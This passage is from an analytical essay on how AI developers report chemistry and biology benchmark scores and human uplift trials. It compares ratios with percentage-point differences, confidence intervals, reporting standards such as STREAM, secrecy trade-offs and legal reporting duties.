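k = exp √[(h₀/s₀)² + (h₁/s₁)²].

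Readers can calculate h₀ and h₁ from each group's standard deviation and size. The formula for the ratio is unreliable when s₀ is close to zero.

### Benchmark results

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results in chemistry and biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model attempts on its own. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for giving further details.

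To meet the minimum, a report must give the number of questions, the model's score and a measure of its uncertainty. If the developer compares the model with people, the report must also give their number, qualifications, average score and the time they had. Full credit also requires an interval for the human score and the scores that the developer would treat as evidence of a dangerous capability. A report with full credit therefore passes the test, but one that meets only the minimum fails because readers can't tell how uncertain the comparison is.

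The standard's invented examples meet its requirements. In one, a model scores 47.3% (interval 42.1–52.5%) and experts average 62% (51.7–72.3%). The model is 14.7 points behind the experts (interval about 3 to 26 points), and its score is 0.76 times theirs (about 0.63 to 0.93). Neither the gap nor the ratio measures uplift, because a model that scores below experts might still help a novice a great deal.

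In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write STREAM, applied it to reports that companies had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They found 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly met in one or more reports, and the other seven in none. For its best-reported benchmark, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had credited Anthropic with a high level of detail, so even a detailed report can omit much of what STREAM requires.

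Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test, but none published enough to meet the proposed standards. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals.

The format of that test also affected the result. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later used a harder version, which requires picking every correct answer, and measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The ratio of o3's score to o1's rose from 1 to 1.26, and the difference rose from 0 to 9 points. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, they had to compare Gemini's score on the easier version with experts' scores on the harder one, which favors the model.

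### Uplift trials

STREAM doesn't cover uplift trials, so Reed and colleagues did not score Anthropic's. An appendix gives provisional advice on describing the task, the participants and the control group, but not on how to state the effect. It does refer evaluators to CONSORT, which calls for both relative and absolute measures for binary outcomes.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) comes closest to a full standard for these trials. One of its 33 guidelines is to report the effect in its original units, a standardized effect size, 95% intervals and p-values. Another is to report each group's mean, standard deviation and size, which is enough to calculate the ratio of the means as well.

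Anthropic's weapons-planning trial illustrates what such a rule would add. The published scores were 25% ± 13% without Claude Opus 4 and 63% ± 13% with it. If the undefined "±" is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% intervals are about 26 to 50 points for the 38-point difference and 1.7 to 3.6 for the ratio of 2.5. If 13% is instead the margin of a 95% interval, they widen to about 20 to 56 points and 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, the interval for the ratio includes 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk.

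Kelly and colleagues also tell researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice, and to check for ceiling effects in a pilot. Such a check might have shown that Anthropic's 5x threshold could not be reached.

Their advice on statistical significance suits safety trials less well. They recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They would keep the usual 0.05, correct only leniently for multiple tests, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. If a report gives the effect size and its confidence interval, readers can apply either standard.

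### The harmful capability uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure of uplift:

U = HAI / H.

H is people's performance with ordinary tools such as web search, and HAI is their performance when they also have AI. If people score 20% without AI and 50% with it, the ratio U (HAI/H) is 2.5 and the difference is 30 percentage points.

One argument for U is that it has no units and so allows comparisons between studies with different scales. That works only if zero on each scale means no performance at all. The list of past trials offered with this argument gives a U of 1.15 for OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, whose scale started at 1 and so does not meet this condition.

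When H is zero, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense for a person who is known to be incapable of the task. But a small control group with no successes doesn't prove that the task is impossible without AI. In a small trial, one success in ten with AI and none without gives an infinite U, while ten successes with AI and one without give a U of only 10.

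They give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would cause concern. Like Anthropic's 5x threshold, this is impossible to reach on a percentage scale if the control group averages more than 20%. A trial planned around such a large effect may also be too small to reliably detect smaller ones. By a standard approximation, a trial needs 76 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, but more than 700 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

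One of STREAM's invented examples uses a difference instead, with a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points as one of its warning signs. If the control group scores 5%, a fivefold rise is a gain of 20 points, so the ratio threshold is reached first. If the control group scores 25%, only the difference threshold can be reached, because a 30-point gain is a ratio of 2.2 and a fivefold rise would require a score of 125%.

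Vaccaro and colleagues' reporting rules are better than their choice of metric. Under the rules, developers would publish scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, along with the ratios and confidence intervals. Readers could then calculate the differences between scores, though Vaccaro and colleagues don't specify whether the intervals are for the scores or the ratios. The score for AI alone would help show whether participants added anything to the model's own answers.

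### What the scores refer to

Even accurate averages can be hard to interpret. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift trials, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The paper identifies nine problems and nine remedies. It does not cover statistical estimation, so it gives no rules on ratios or differences, but several of the problems affect both.

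A model can change during a trial. One interviewee's team found that a publicly available model was refusing more requests than when they started planning their study. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee a fixed version for the duration of a trial.

Control groups are also hard to keep away from AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed with only the internet and 30% succeed with a model. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, that group's success rate rises to 15%. The measured ratio falls from 3 to 2, and the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Interviewees suggested monitoring participants, lending them restricted laptops and not penalizing those who later admit to cheating.

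Users differ in their skill with AI, and they improve over time. One interviewee expected that people who had never used generative AI would gain little from it at first but might succeed after six months of learning. A trial's result can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. Evaluators can measure participants' skill with AI, balance it between groups or train participants beforehand.

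The baseline also changes, because ordinary tools increasingly include AI. Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to choose an earlier technology for the control group to represent, based on the decision being made, and to state which one they chose. The table compares this with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Baseline | Raw scores | Sample size | Intervals | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
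| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | People, or another comparison with reasons | Model and people | Questions and people | For the model; for people only with full credit | Score ranges and when the developer set them, for full credit |
| Kelly and colleagues | A control condition, with reasons | Mean and standard deviation for each group | Each group | 95% | Smallest effect that matters, fixed in advance |
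| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with ordinary tools | People, AI, and both together | Enough for 95% power | Yes, but unclear for which figures | Limits on the ratio, set by regulators |
| Paskov and colleagues | Explicit and suited to the decision | No rule | No rule | No rule | No numerical rule |

### Secrecy

The main objection to fuller reporting is that some details could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues' examples include detailed information on acquiring weapons, on completing critical steps of an attack, and on pathogens when that information is not widely known. A group's average score does not fall into any of these categories. An attacker learns little more from reading that scores rose from 25% to 63% than from reading "2.5x", since both show that the model helps. Anthropic published both averages. The objection is stronger for scores on individual steps, from which an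 attacker could learn where a model is most useful.

Publishing the ratio alone therefore protects very little, and it prevents readers from calculating the difference. A company could publish ranges instead. If it reported 20–30% for the control group and 60–70% for the group with the model, the difference would be between 30 and 50 points and the ratio between 2 and 3.5. Ranges tell readers less about the ratio when the baseline is low. With 0–5% for the control group and 10–15% with the model, the difference is between 5 and 15 points, but the ratio could be anything from 2 upwards. The company would also have to report sampling error separately, because these ranges don't account for it.

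The third option is to give the full data to outside reviewers. Under STREAM, a report can omit sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and provides a statement for the report. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes minimal disclosure, in which a company only makes assertions about its internal tests, from comprehensive disclosure, which includes full reports of methods, thresholds and results.

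What the public learns also depends on what the reviewers may publish. If they may say only that the testing followed good practice, the public sees neither the ratio nor the difference. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can secure publication rights by contract, but that this depends on their bargaining power with the developer.

The best arrangement is probably for companies to publish the averages, intervals and group sizes, and to show reviewers the tasks, grading rubrics and individual answers. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to put much of the material meant for reviewers in public repositories, which would be reckless for a trial of weapons planning. Their framework also includes verification by an independent party, which suits such trials better.

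These standards don't help if a company never mentions a trial. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful uplift. For four of them, they found no figure for the effect, only a statement that it was not significant. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers explain what prevented publication and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting.

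### Legal duties

According to Paskov and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the EU's code of practice. These descriptions cover whether companies test their models and report on them, but not what form the results should take.

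For a simple trial, a reporting rule would need to require only six numbers to guarantee that readers could recover both the relative and absolute measures: the average, margin of error and group size for people with the model, and the same three for people without it. A general duty to report results would not guarantee this, since a company could meet it by publishing only a ratio such as "2.5x".
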